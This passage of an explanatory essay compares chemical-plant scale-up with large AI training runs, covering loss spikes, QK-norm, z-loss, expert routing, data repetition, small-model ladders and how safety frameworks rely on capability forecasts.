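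Companies have less reason to describe a plant that worked, and describing it may help their competitors. Kunii and Levenspiel list several successful fluidized-bed processes, including one for acrylonitrile, a raw material for plastics and fibres, and note that few details of their development have been published. In 1950 the German company BASF opened an ore-roasting plant that handled 30 tons a day, and it quickly scaled the design up to 120 tons a day. The BASF process is far less famous than Hydrocol, even though it handled solids, and solids processes did worst in the RAND data.

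According to Kunii and Levenspiel, some designers avoid fluidized beds altogether because of a few well-known disasters. Accident reports are useful for learning how a failure happens, but estimating how likely it is requires a sample that includes successes.

RAND's sample is better in this respect, because Merrow and colleagues asked companies not to pick a plant only because it had gone badly or cost more than expected. But the companies had the final say over which plants to include, and Merrow and colleagues had to drop 14 of the 58 plants they received data on because too much was missing. Some companies declined to take part because their archives were incomplete, so the sample may over-represent well-run ones. Confidentiality agreements also kept the data on individual plants secret, so outsiders can't test the formula. *Industry Information Practices and the Failure to Remember*,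 a later RAND study, assessed how 19 companies handled such information.

Published cases in AI probably have the opposite bias, because no agency investigates a training run that falls short of its forecast. Someone who relied only on published cases would probably overestimate both the danger of chemical scale-up and the accuracy of training-run forecasts.

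## What goes wrong in large training runs that small ones did not show

A few AI developers have described in detail what went wrong in their large runs. Many of the problems had not appeared in the small runs they used for planning, and some barely showed in the loss.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows that a loss curve can leave out much of the trouble in a run. Four of the models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves almost coincided. But the team had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat steps once for the 3.7-billion-parameter model, 43 times for the 7-billion one and 13 times for the 32-billion one. The last two trained on the same text in the same order, so the data alone can't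 explain the difference between them. The published curves omit the discarded steps, so the runs look smoother than they were.

The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first phase of its training. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9, and the other four at most 1.2. Most of the largest model's rollbacks followed a sudden spike in its loss. Near step 199,555, the loss went from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps of it. Training got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000, which suggests that the later checkpoint was already close to failure although its loss looked normal.

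*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that avoiding the tokens or batches that set off a loss spike doesn't remove a model's tendency to spike.

### Marin's 32-billion-parameter run

Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble, and trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had also gone smoothly, so it used much the same recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model. In a retrospective, Marin reports that this run had many more loss spikes than the earlier ones. For about 70,000 steps, or 2.3 trillion tokens, the loss came back down after every spike. Outside experts disagreed about whether the spikes mattered.

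The loss then spiked and settled at a slightly higher level than before. By step 80,000, the limits Marin had added no longer prevented spikes. The table lists what Marin tried.

| Attempted fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter limit on the gradient (the calculated adjustments), from step 56,400 | spikes continued |
| Limit on unusually large changes to the weights, from about step 72,200 | spikes continued, perhaps smaller |
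| Skipping steps with unusually large changes | spikes continued |
| Restart from step 80,000 with a rebuilt optimizer state | stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
| Restart from step 80,000 with another optimizer, Muon | spiked a little later, then the loss kept rising |
| Restart from step 80,000 with QK-norm | spikes stopped |

Marin had also accidentally switched off the second of these limits for several thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made things worse.

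QK-norm changes the model's attention layers, as explained in the next part. Marin kept the existing weights, added QK-norm and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes then disappeared.

QK-norm is the most likely reason for the recovery, although its effect wasn't isolated. The learning rate was also temporarily low, which can stabilize a run by itself. But that effect should have worn off soon after the learning rate rose again, and the run stayed stable for the next 80,000 steps. Other fixes might also have worked. Marin points out that Meta apparently managed without QK-norm in Llama 3 models far bigger than this one, and suspects that better settings could have been enough.

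According to Marin's report from the time, the team knew QK-norm was a good idea but thought it could do without it, partly because the trials had gone so well. Even a trial of a larger model can only rule out problems that appear before the trial ends, and the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on more than two trillion tokens before it failed.

### How attention logits grow

In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers. The model compares one token's query q with another token's key k by calculating an attention logit:

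z = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d)/√d

Each earlier token gets a share of the attention proportional to eᶻ, where z is its logit. A token whose logit is higher than another's by 1 gets 2.7 times as much attention, and one whose logit is higher by 10 gets 22,000 times as much. When the logits are very large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token. Small adjustments to the weights then hardly change how the attention is distributed, so the model has trouble learning to attend to other tokens.

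Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that attention logits grow because the queries and keys get larger, not because they align more closely. If both double in size, the logit quadruples. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, suggests that this growth can reinforce itself, because if stronger attention lowers the loss, training strengthens it further.

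QK-norm breaks this loop by rescaling every query and key to a fixed size before the model multiplies them. If the entries of each vector have a root-mean-square of 1, the logit can't exceed √d, which is 11.3 for a typical head dimension d of 128.

A runaway reaction has the same kind of feedback loop, but an engineer can calculate how much harder a larger vessel will be to cool. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for attention, and Marin's 70-billion-parameter trial was more stable than its 32-billion-parameter run.

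### Causing the failure in a small model

Wortsman and colleagues showed that researchers can study this instability in small models. They trained models of different sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without QK-norm, the highest workable learning rate fell as models grew, so a rate that was safe for a small model could make a larger one fail. Small models failed in the same way at higher learning rates. With QK-norm, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at 0.3.

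The team then predicted a failure from smaller runs. Every run whose largest attention logit rose above 10,000 had diverged, meaning that its loss went up and didn't recover. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the largest logit at step 2,000 across model sizes. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. Step 2,000 is 2% of the way through a normal 100,000-step run, so this kind of test takes little compute.

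To check whether the logits themselves caused the damage, the researchers forced them to chosen levels in a model with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention layers.

Hyperparameter transfer rules kept the best learning rate the same across model sizes, but models without QK-norm still failed at high learning rates.

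The same approach revealed a less obvious problem. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrink as models grow, and in a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, they had become about as small as the constant, which roughly halves each step. The model still trained, and its loss curve alone gave no reason to suspect a fault, but lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved its loss.

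Raising the learning rate of a small model is probably the closest developers have come to heating T2's mixture in a sealed cell, because it reproduces one condition of the large run without its size. But Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, while Marin's model had sudden spikes. QK-norm's success on Marin's model suggests that the two problems have a common cause, but it doesn't show that developers could have predicted the spikes by training a small model at a high learning rate.

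### Where QK-norm falls short

Many versions of QK-norm multiply the rescaled queries and keys by a learned factor, called a gain, which lets the logits grow again. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* reports this growth in longer runs and larger models. Without QK-norm, growth in the attention scales led to abrupt jumps in the loss. With QK-norm and learned gains, the scales kept growing while the loss stayed almost flat, and the gradient rose only later. The team removed the learned gains. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model also avoids learned gains, and according to Dial it uses a fixed factor of 1.3 instead.

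*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes another gap, in which a few attention heads grew until they dominated the others. An attention layer has several heads, each of which compares tokens in its own way. The model normalised the queries and keys of all its heads together, as Ai2's OLMo 3 does. This controls their combined size but allows a few heads to grow at the expense of the rest, which happened with the Muon optimizer. Normalising each head separately fixed the problem. A safeguard that worked with one optimizer may therefore need retesting when the developer changes optimizers.

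Other developers limit the logits directly. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, which was trained with a method that clips queries and keys to keep the logits from becoming too large.

### Faults that are rare or slow

Before launching its 535-billion-parameter run, Marin spent about a month running as much as it could on the new hardware. Dial writes that the aim was to find problems nobody was looking for, partly by reading many plots by hand.

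In about one run in ten, the weights of the output layer suddenly shrank at about one step in 10,000. The cause was an error in a calculation split across several chips. Marin rewrote the calculation to set explicitly how it was divided among the chips.

A short trial would probably miss such a fault. If the fault occurs at random in the affected runs, a single 2,000-step trial has only a 1.8% chance of encountering it, and 20 such trials have about a 31% chance of encountering it at least once. The full run took about 390,000 steps, so an affected run of that length would have hit the fault roughly 39 times.

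The weakness in T2's cooling system likewise didn't show during its many good batches. Marin could remove the programming error completely, but engineers can't make valves that never stick, so they install a backup.

Hardware faults also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If one chip in 100,000 makes an unnoticed error each day, a 64-chip trial will have an error about every four years, while a run on 8,192 chips will have one about every 12 days. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors. The company trained its base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 chips with software that produces exactly the same numbers whenever it repeats a step. After a restart, engineers can compare the repeated steps with the originals, and any difference points to a fault. This slows training somewhat, because the chips have to add numbers in a fixed order.

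Marin's second discovery was the fault in the embeddings described earlier, which appeared when their learning rate rose by a factor of only 1.2. At a factor of 1.4, the gradient spikes also kept growing during training. The test showed that the settings had almost no safety margin, and it took only about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/300,000 of the compute planned for the full run.

The third fault appeared only in models trained on far more text than usual for their size. The output layer gives each candidate next token a logit y, and the token's probability is eʸ/Z, where Z is the sum of eʸ over all tokens. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting. Hyperball, Marin's optimizer, fixed the size of the output layer's weights but not the learned gain just before them. The gain kept growing, the logits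 grew with it, and eventually the loss diverged.

The remedy is z-loss, a small penalty proportional to (log Z)², and Marin kept it in the recipe. Wortsman and colleagues had used it against a similar drift that began late in training.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* suggests why short trials are particularly misleading here. Learned gains greatly reduced fast spikes in its models, but a slower instability could still develop in the output layer during long training. The gains would therefore look better in a short comparison, which would end before the slower instability appeared.

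This slow growth resembles the build-up of an impurity in a recycle loop, which a short trial also misses. The z-loss penalty acts like a purge because it pushes harder the further log Z drifts from zero. An engineer can calculate the impurity's final level from the flows, but a developer has no equivalent calculation for a learned gain and can only run longer trials or monitor the gain directly.

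### Tokens that miss their experts

In a mixture of experts, the router may send too many tokens to one expert. Many systems limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, because chips work fastest with fixed amounts of data. Tokens over the limit skip the expert and continue to the next layer.

When Marin lengthened the context of a mixture-of-experts model, the share of dropped tokens rose from about 7% to 40%. A likely reason is that a group of chips handling a fixed number of tokens then holds fewer, longer documents, so its tokens are more alike and tend to be routed to the same experts.

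For example, suppose a layer has eight experts, four specialising in code and four in prose, and each has room for 1.25 times its average share of tokens. A batch with equal amounts of code and prose fits. If the whole batch comes from one long program, the four code experts receive twice their average share and drop 37.5% of those tokens. This problem would not appear in a ladder of small models trained on short texts.

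Hydrocol had a comparable problem when bubbles carried gas past the catalyst. In both cases, some material misses the part of the system meant to change it, and how much depends on conditions that the small trial didn't have. But a dropped token still goes through the other layers, and developers can count dropped tokens exactly, while Hydrocol's operators had to infer what was happening inside the reactor. Developers should count dropped tokens because a longer context also changes the loss directly, so they can't detect the problem from the loss alone.

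Microsoft AI found that dropping tokens can also distort small experiments. Even when few tokens were dropped, the best method of balancing tokens across experts could differ from the best method without dropping. The company switched to a system that sends every token to its chosen experts, no matter how many tokens each expert receives.

MAI-Base-1's loss spiked several times early in training, mostly on code, when a disproportionate number of tokens went to a few experts. The loss recovered each time without intervention.

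Microsoft AI traced some of the early imbalance between experts to the way training starts. At first, attention averages over the preceding tokens, which makes tokens look alike, so they are sent to the same experts. The effect gets stronger in deeper layers, so a shallow small model would understate the problem. In one example, the busiest expert received about four times the average number of tokens. When the company made the attention layers start with an output of zero, the figure fell to 1.6 times.

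### Text that repeats more in a longer run

A large training run may repeat data that a small run with the same mixture uses only once. Mathematics made up 5.4% of MAI-Base-1's pretraining mixture, but Microsoft AI had only about 300 billion distinct tokens of it, so the model trained on this text more than five times over the full 30 trillion tokens. The smallest model on the company's ladder has 365 million active parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would need only 4 billion tokens of mathematics and would not repeat any of them.

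Larger models are better at memorising text, so repetition harms them more. They also run out of new things to learn from a source sooner. Near-duplicates make this worse because they hide the repetition. If a source contains five slightly different copies of every document, a model that goes through it four times has in effect trained on each document 20 times. Bryant and Liu's scaling law includes a penalty for repeated text, but a developer who counts near-duplicates as distinct will underestimate the penalty.

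Microsoft AI may have seen the result in an earlier generation of its models. It compared two candidate mixtures, one with extra science and engineering text and one that was about half code. In small runs, the science mixture gave a lower loss on held-out science text, as expected. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing nothing else. On science text, the science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway through training and finished ahead.

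Two sources contained good science text but had more near-duplicates and less variety than the others. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. Microsoft AI hypothesizes that they helped small models a lot but gave large ones little further benefit. This is plausible but unproven, because the mixtures also differed in other ways and the company trained only one large model on each.

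*K2-Horizon* found that mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly but soon stop helping, while web text becomes more valuable as models grow. Using results from small models, it predicted that the best of three data mixtures at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion, though by only about two points on average. Developers can sometimes foresee such a reversal by fitting a trend for each mixture, but not by picking the best mixture at a single model size.

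Microsoft AI now removes duplicates, including separately written documents with nearly the same content, in several stages. It also limits any source to eight repetitions. In its ladder runs, it shrinks the sources so that small models repeat them as often as the target model will. For the 365-million-parameter model above, that would mean cutting the mathematics data to about 750 million tokens.

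Engineers do something similar when they add an impurity to a pilot plant at the level they expect in the full-size one. An impurity accumulates in the plant, though, whereas repeated text harms a model through memorisation. A small model also memorises less, so the same number of repetitions may still harm it less than they would harm the target model.

### A bad shuffle and a leaked test

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had another problem after QK-norm stabilized it. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the loss on held-out text didn't change. Such a shift usually happens when a developer changes the data mixture, but Marin hadn't changed it.

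The cause was probably the shuffle. To save memory, Marin calculated each document's place in the training order from a simple formula:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

Here x is the position in the training order, p(x) is the document's position in the dataset, N is the number of documents, and a and b are fixed. If a and N have no common factor, every document appears exactly once. But if a is 3 and b is 0, for example, the model trains on documents 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, and a batch of 8,192 documents comes from a span of only about 25,000. If neighbouring documents are alike, the model trains on long stretches of similar text. A short trial might end within the first stretch.

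Marin went back to step 160,000 and switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary form of x into halves and scrambles them over several rounds. This shuffle still uses every document once but spreads neighbouring documents much more widely. The shift didn't return, and the loss on held-out text improved. Marin had also replaced some of the mathematics data and later added Python code, so the shuffle may not account for all the improvement.

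Marin replaced the mathematics data partly because answers from the GSM8K test had leaked into training. The leak appears to have lowered the model's score, though such leaks normally raise scores. The leaked answers left out the calculation notes that appear in the standard version of the test, so the model assigned those notes very low probability. The model scored 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with. With the new data and shuffle, it scored 69.1%.

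## How each field chooses the next step in size

Some faults appear only at a larger size, so a trial has to be big enough to reveal them and small enough that a failure is tolerable. Chemical engineers have rules of thumb and standard tests for choosing the next step, while AI developers are still working out theirs, often against a deadline.

### How far chemical engineers jump

The usual step in size depends on what the process handles. As a rough guide, a full-size plant may produce several hundred times as much as its pilot if all the materials are gases, but often only tens of times as much if they include solids or thick liquids. Engineers often design heat exchangers and distillation columns for familiar liquids without a pilot, because they can calculate their size from physical data.

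The scale-up ratio alone is a poor guide to risk. Some reactors consist of thousands of identical tubes filled with catalyst and surrounded by coolant. A pilot with one full-size tube reproduces the conditions in all of them, so even a 10,000-fold step mainly adds the problem of distributing the gas and coolant evenly. But Morton's dye process overheated more often after a move to a reactor only twice as large.

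A demonstration plant is worth building if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a failed full-size plant would waste $500 million, and engineers put the chance of failure at 40%. If a demonstration plant would cut that to 15%, it is worth building as long as it costs less than $125 million, including the cost of the delay. These probabilities are guesses, but the case is clearly stronger for a process with solids, recycle loops or variable raw materials, where problems can take months to appear. The case is weak if a cheap test would provide the same information.

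### Scaling down the large plant's problems

One kind of cheap test is scale-down, in which engineers work out which conditions will be worse in the full-size plant and reproduce them in a small rig. In a large fermentation tank, for example, sugar enters at one point, so microbes near the inlet get too much and those far away get too little. A small, well-stirred vessel doesn't have this problem.

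Engineers can reproduce a large tank's uneven sugar levels in a small rig by pumping the culture out of a vessel, through a tube where the sugar enters, and back again. With 9 litres in the vessel, 1 litre in the tube and a flow of 2 litres a minute, the microbes spend 30 seconds in the tube on each pass and an average of four and a half minutes in the vessel between passes. The engineers choose these times to match measurements or simulations of the large tank. If the yield falls, they can change the feed or the strain of microbe before anyone builds the plant, although the rig tests only the problem they thought to reproduce.

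The shrunken data sources in Microsoft AI's ladder runs serve the same purpose.

### Testing for runaway reactions

To assess the danger of a runaway reaction without reproducing the large vessel's cooling, engineers can assume that the cooling fails completely and calculate how hot the mixture would get. Francis Stoessel, a Swiss specialist in process safety, used this worst case in the 1990s to sort reactions into five criticality classes.

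The highest temperature the intended reaction can reach is

T = T₀ + X × Q/c

where T₀ is the operating temperature, X is the fraction of the reactants that has not yet reacted when cooling fails, Q is the heat the full reaction releases per kilogram, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. The class depends on how T compares with two other temperatures. One is the equipment's limit, which is the boiling point in an open vessel or the temperature at which a sealed vessel reaches its maximum safe pressure. The other is the temperature from which the mixture, with no cooling, would take 24 hours to reach a runaway decomposition.

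The same hypothetical mixture can fall into any of the five classes. The reaction runs at 80°C and releases 200 kilojoules per kilogram. Warming the mixture by one degree takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram, so the full reaction would heat it by 100 degrees. The mixture boils at 120°C, and its 24-hour decomposition temperature is 150°C. The sealed vessel can withstand the pressure up to 200°C.

| Unreacted when cooling fails | Vessel | Highest temperature from the reaction | Equipment limit | Class |
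|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | open | 100°C | 120°C | 1 |
| 20% | sealed | 100°C | 200°C | 2 |
| 50% | open | 130°C | 120°C | 3 |
| 100% | open | 180°C | 120°C | 4 |
| 100% | sealed | 180°C | 200°C | 5 |

In classes 1 and 2, the reaction can't heat the mixture enough to make it boil or decompose dangerously. In class 3, it can make the mixture boil but not decompose dangerously. In class 4, only the heat removed by boiling prevents the decomposition, so the condenser or vent has to cope with the vapour. In class 5, boiling can't be relied on to prevent it, and engineers should normally redesign the process. T2's fuel additive process would probably have been in class 5, because the reactor's rupture disk was set too high to open before the second reaction began.

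A class applies only to the procedure and vessel that the engineers assessed. Adding all the ingredients at once, as Morton did, instead of gradually would move the invented mixture from class 1 to class 4. US safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals therefore require a formal review before any process change other than a like-for-like replacement. The company must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, the new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it.

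### Drafting the full-size plant first

Conventionally, a company finishes its laboratory work, builds a pilot plant and only then designs the full-size plant. Chaouki and Sotudeh-Gharebagh call this linear scale-up. In PEARL's preface, they blame it for many failures and write that most industrial processes fail early in operation, though they give no figures.

Their iterative method instead starts from a draft design of the full-size plant. The company looks for the assumptions it is least sure of and settles each one with more chemistry, a computer model, or a cold model, which reproduces the flow without the reaction. It revises the draft and repeats these steps until the remaining doubts are acceptable. If it still needs a small pilot, it can pay another company to run the tests.

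For example, a draft might show that a plant would stay profitable if its catalyst lasted half as long as hoped, but would lose money if a tenth of the gas bypassed the catalyst. The company should then build a wide cold model and watch how air bubbles through the powder before paying for a long catalyst trial. In the linear sequence, it might have run the catalyst trial first because that was easier to do in the laboratory.

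The method depends on a draft good enough to show which doubts matter, and the draft won't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. A general-purpose pilot might find such a hazard by accident, which is a reason to keep that kind of pilot when the process is very new.

### Marin's ladder and its deadline

Marin also planned its 535-billion-parameter run backwards from the result it wanted. Dial writes that the team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from 15 July 2026 and wanted the best model it could finish by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 as a buffer. Every week the team decided whether to launch or spend another week making the software faster. A week's delay cuts the training time from 80 days to 73, so it is worthwhile only if the extra work makes training at least 9.6% faster.

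Placing different experts on different chips let Marin train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of about 360 billion, with the same 23 billion active (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). The model's size therefore depended on what the hardware could run quickly as well as on the scaling law.

The ladder had four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters and used about 1% of the final run's compute, according to Huxiu. Marin used it to forecast the loss and also found abnormal gradients, which led the team to keep z-loss in the recipe. Marin chose the data using separate small runs. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the team sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture. With only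 about five runs per group, the fitted relationship between the groups and the scores has to be fairly simple.

The forecast also served to detect faults during the large run. If the measured loss rises well above the prediction, something is probably wrong, even if the curve looks smooth. But an alarm based on this difference can't reliably detect deviations smaller than the forecast's own error. Li and Liu found that Marin's law was off by 2% to 3% early in the run, so an alarm set at 1% could have gone off without any fault. A developer can make the alarm more sensitive by comparing the shape of the large run's loss curve with the shapes of the ladder models' curves. *Scaling with Collapse* recommends watching for departures from the single curve that well-matched runs share.

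A developer can also use a scaling law to estimate how much shortening a late run would raise the loss. By Hoffmann's constants, cutting the last 15 days from an 80-day run on 18 trillion tokens would raise it by only about 0.004, far less than the 1% error Marin accepts in its forecasts. But the developer has to decide early, because it would need to lower the learning rate faster from then on. Marin's learning rate fell in a straight line to 5% of its peak, and a run on that schedule stopped 15 days early would still be at about 23%. Its loss would be higher than the formula predicts, because the model would miss the gains that come as the learning rate falls. Marin's run finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

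### Microsoft AI's ladder and its measure of efficiency

Microsoft AI used its ladder mainly to choose a design. It set the size of every model in the family from the number of layers. The width is the number of layers times 256/3, so a 12-layer model has a width of 1,024 and a 78-layer model has a width of 6,656. The other dimensions follow similar rules. This keeps the models in the same proportions, as geometric similarity does for tanks. *Meta Expert* (2026), a study of sharing experts between layers, uses a similar ladder with 12, 16, 20 and 24 layers.

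To judge a proposed change, Microsoft AI first fits a curve with an irreducible loss, L = E + A/Cᵅ, to its current baseline design. It then trains the new design with compute C′, measures its loss L′, and calculates how much compute the baseline would need to match it. The efficiency gain is

(A/(L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

Suppose the baseline has a reducible loss of 0.50 and the new design reaches 0.48 with the same compute. With an exponent of 0.155, from Hoffmann's constants, the efficiency gain is (0.50/0.48)^(1/0.155), or 1.30, so the baseline would need 30% more compute to match the new design. This calculation extends the curve only a little beyond measured runs, so an error in E matters much less than in a forecast of the target run.

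Microsoft AI repeats the comparison at several sizes because an improvement often shrinks as compute rises. A change whose gain persists becomes part of the next baseline. Raising the number of experts per layer from 256 to 512 gave an efficiency gain of 1.19, and 1,024 experts gave 1.35. The company still chose 512 because more experts would have made the model harder to train and run efficiently.

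Microsoft AI can also measure the efficiency gain by training time. Putting experts in every layer, with one expert shared by all tokens, had a gain of 1.03 by compute but 0.82 by time, so the baseline could reach the same loss in 18% less time. The company kept its alternating layers. It usually compares designs by compute because a better-optimised program could change the time figure.

Models on the ladder still train on fewer tokens for their size than the final model does. Microsoft AI tests most architectural changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but trained MAI-Base-1 at about 865 tokens per active parameter. Marin's runaway logits appeared only in heavily overtrained models, so a design could look efficient and stable on such a ladder but fail when trained for longer.

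Microsoft AI also checks its data mixtures at a larger size, after the earlier case in which the ranking of two mixtures reversed. It retrained the most promising candidates with about 2.8 times the compute used in its search, and the best one still ranked first. That is a small increase, and MAI-Base-1 has almost nine times as many active parameters as the largest model used to explore mixtures, so the order could still change at larger sizes.

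### Arcee's Trinity models

Arcee, an American AI company, trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Mini, as steps towards Trinity Large, and also released them as products. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes all three. By the rule of six, Nano took about 6 × 10²² operations, Mini 1.8 × 10²³ and Large 1.3 × 10²⁴. Nano and Mini together used about 18% as much compute as Large, compared with 1% for Marin's ladder. The two models resemble demonstration plants, which can recover part of their cost by selling what they make.

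The last step was only about sevenfold, yet the first few runs of Large failed. The loss fell normally at first, but then more and more tokens went to a few experts, others stopped contributing, and the loss levelled off far too early. The team lowered the learning rate and made two adjustments to the normalisation layers. Each helped for a time, but the problem came back.

Large was not simply a bigger Mini, which may explain why the smaller models gave so little warning:

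| | Nano | Mini | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 128 | 8 of 128 | 4 of 256 |
| Training sequence length | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

Each token in Large goes through a quarter of the share of experts that it would in the smaller model. Large also used new data and hardware. A chemical engineer would consider this a change of design between the pilot and the full-scale plant.

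With little time left, the team made six changes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts, more precise arithmetic and three more dense layers at the start of the network. The next run was stable, but nobody knows which changes mattered. One of them, z-loss, had no effect at first because a bug had set it to zero. The team turned it on partway through training, at a hundredth of the planned strength, when the largest logit kept growing.

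Changing six things at once would be hard to justify in a chemical plant without a new hazard review. For Arcee, it was a reasonable risk, since another failed run would have wasted time and money but injured no one. However, the next team to use the recipe has to keep all six changes or test them separately.

### What safety rules ask of forecasts

Developers also have to decide when a larger model might be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Their early safety frameworks relied mostly on tests at fixed steps in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. Effective compute is closely related to Microsoft AI's efficiency gain. Hall puts the theoretical efficiency of Marin's 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts at 6.7 times that of its dense recipe, so 10²³ operations with the mixture of experts would count as 6.7 × 10²³ with the dense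 recipe.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests after every doubling, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Developers revise these policies often. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for a full assessment and asked staff for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training before the next round. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the fixed step and tied testing mainly to new systems and planned deployments.

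Anthropic's first policy explicitly allowed for error by aiming to set warning tests that a model would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because the tests were run at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the remaining margin for error was a factor of 1.5. That margin is small compared with the errors in published forecasts of abilities. In Snell and colleagues' study, a prediction could be off by a factor of 5 to 10 in compute and still count as successful.

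The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. This requires the developer to forecast the model's training compute, which takes simple arithmetic, but not its abilities. Pretraining for MAI-Base-1, Trinity Large and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model stayed below the threshold.

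The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of developers who sign it. They commit to estimating when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and to explaining their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. They also commit to running lighter tests during development, at points they may define by time or training compute. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for factors such as later improvements in the model and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code therefore allows for forecast error, but it sets no numerical margin and doesn't require developers to predict a benchmark score before training.

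The best argument for relying on forecasts is that they give a developer more time to prepare. Protecting a model's weights from theft can take many months, and a test halfway through an 80-day run leaves only 40 days before the run ends. Changing or canceling a run is also cheaper before the developer has reserved the chips. But most of the good evidence for forecasting is about predicting loss, while dangerous abilities may appear suddenly or emerge only after reinforcement learning.

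Forecasts for product planning also aim at the most likely result, whereas safety planning needs something closer to Stoessel's worst case. Marin's 129-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than predicted, which was good for its users, but underestimating a model is the more worrying error when the ability being forecast is dangerous. By Hoffmann's constants, a Chinchilla-sized model whose loss is 1% lower than forecast has reached the loss expected from 1.8 times the compute.

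Testing during the run avoids having to predict abilities from loss, but tests at fixed multiples of compute leave long gaps near the end. Marin's large run used about 27 times as much compute as the largest Delphi model. If that Delphi model had been the last one tested, tests at 4 and 16 times its compute would have fallen on days 12 and 47 of an 80-day run, with no tests in the last 33 days. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also tends to perform worse than its training so far would allow, because its learning rate is still high. The developer can copy the checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate quickly and fine-tune it on related tasks before testing it. This takes extra compute and still may not bring out everything that later training would.

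A developer can do both by preparing safeguards for the most capable model within the forecast's range, then testing checkpoints to see whether the range was wide enough. This works only if the developer is willing to pause the run when a result falls outside that range.
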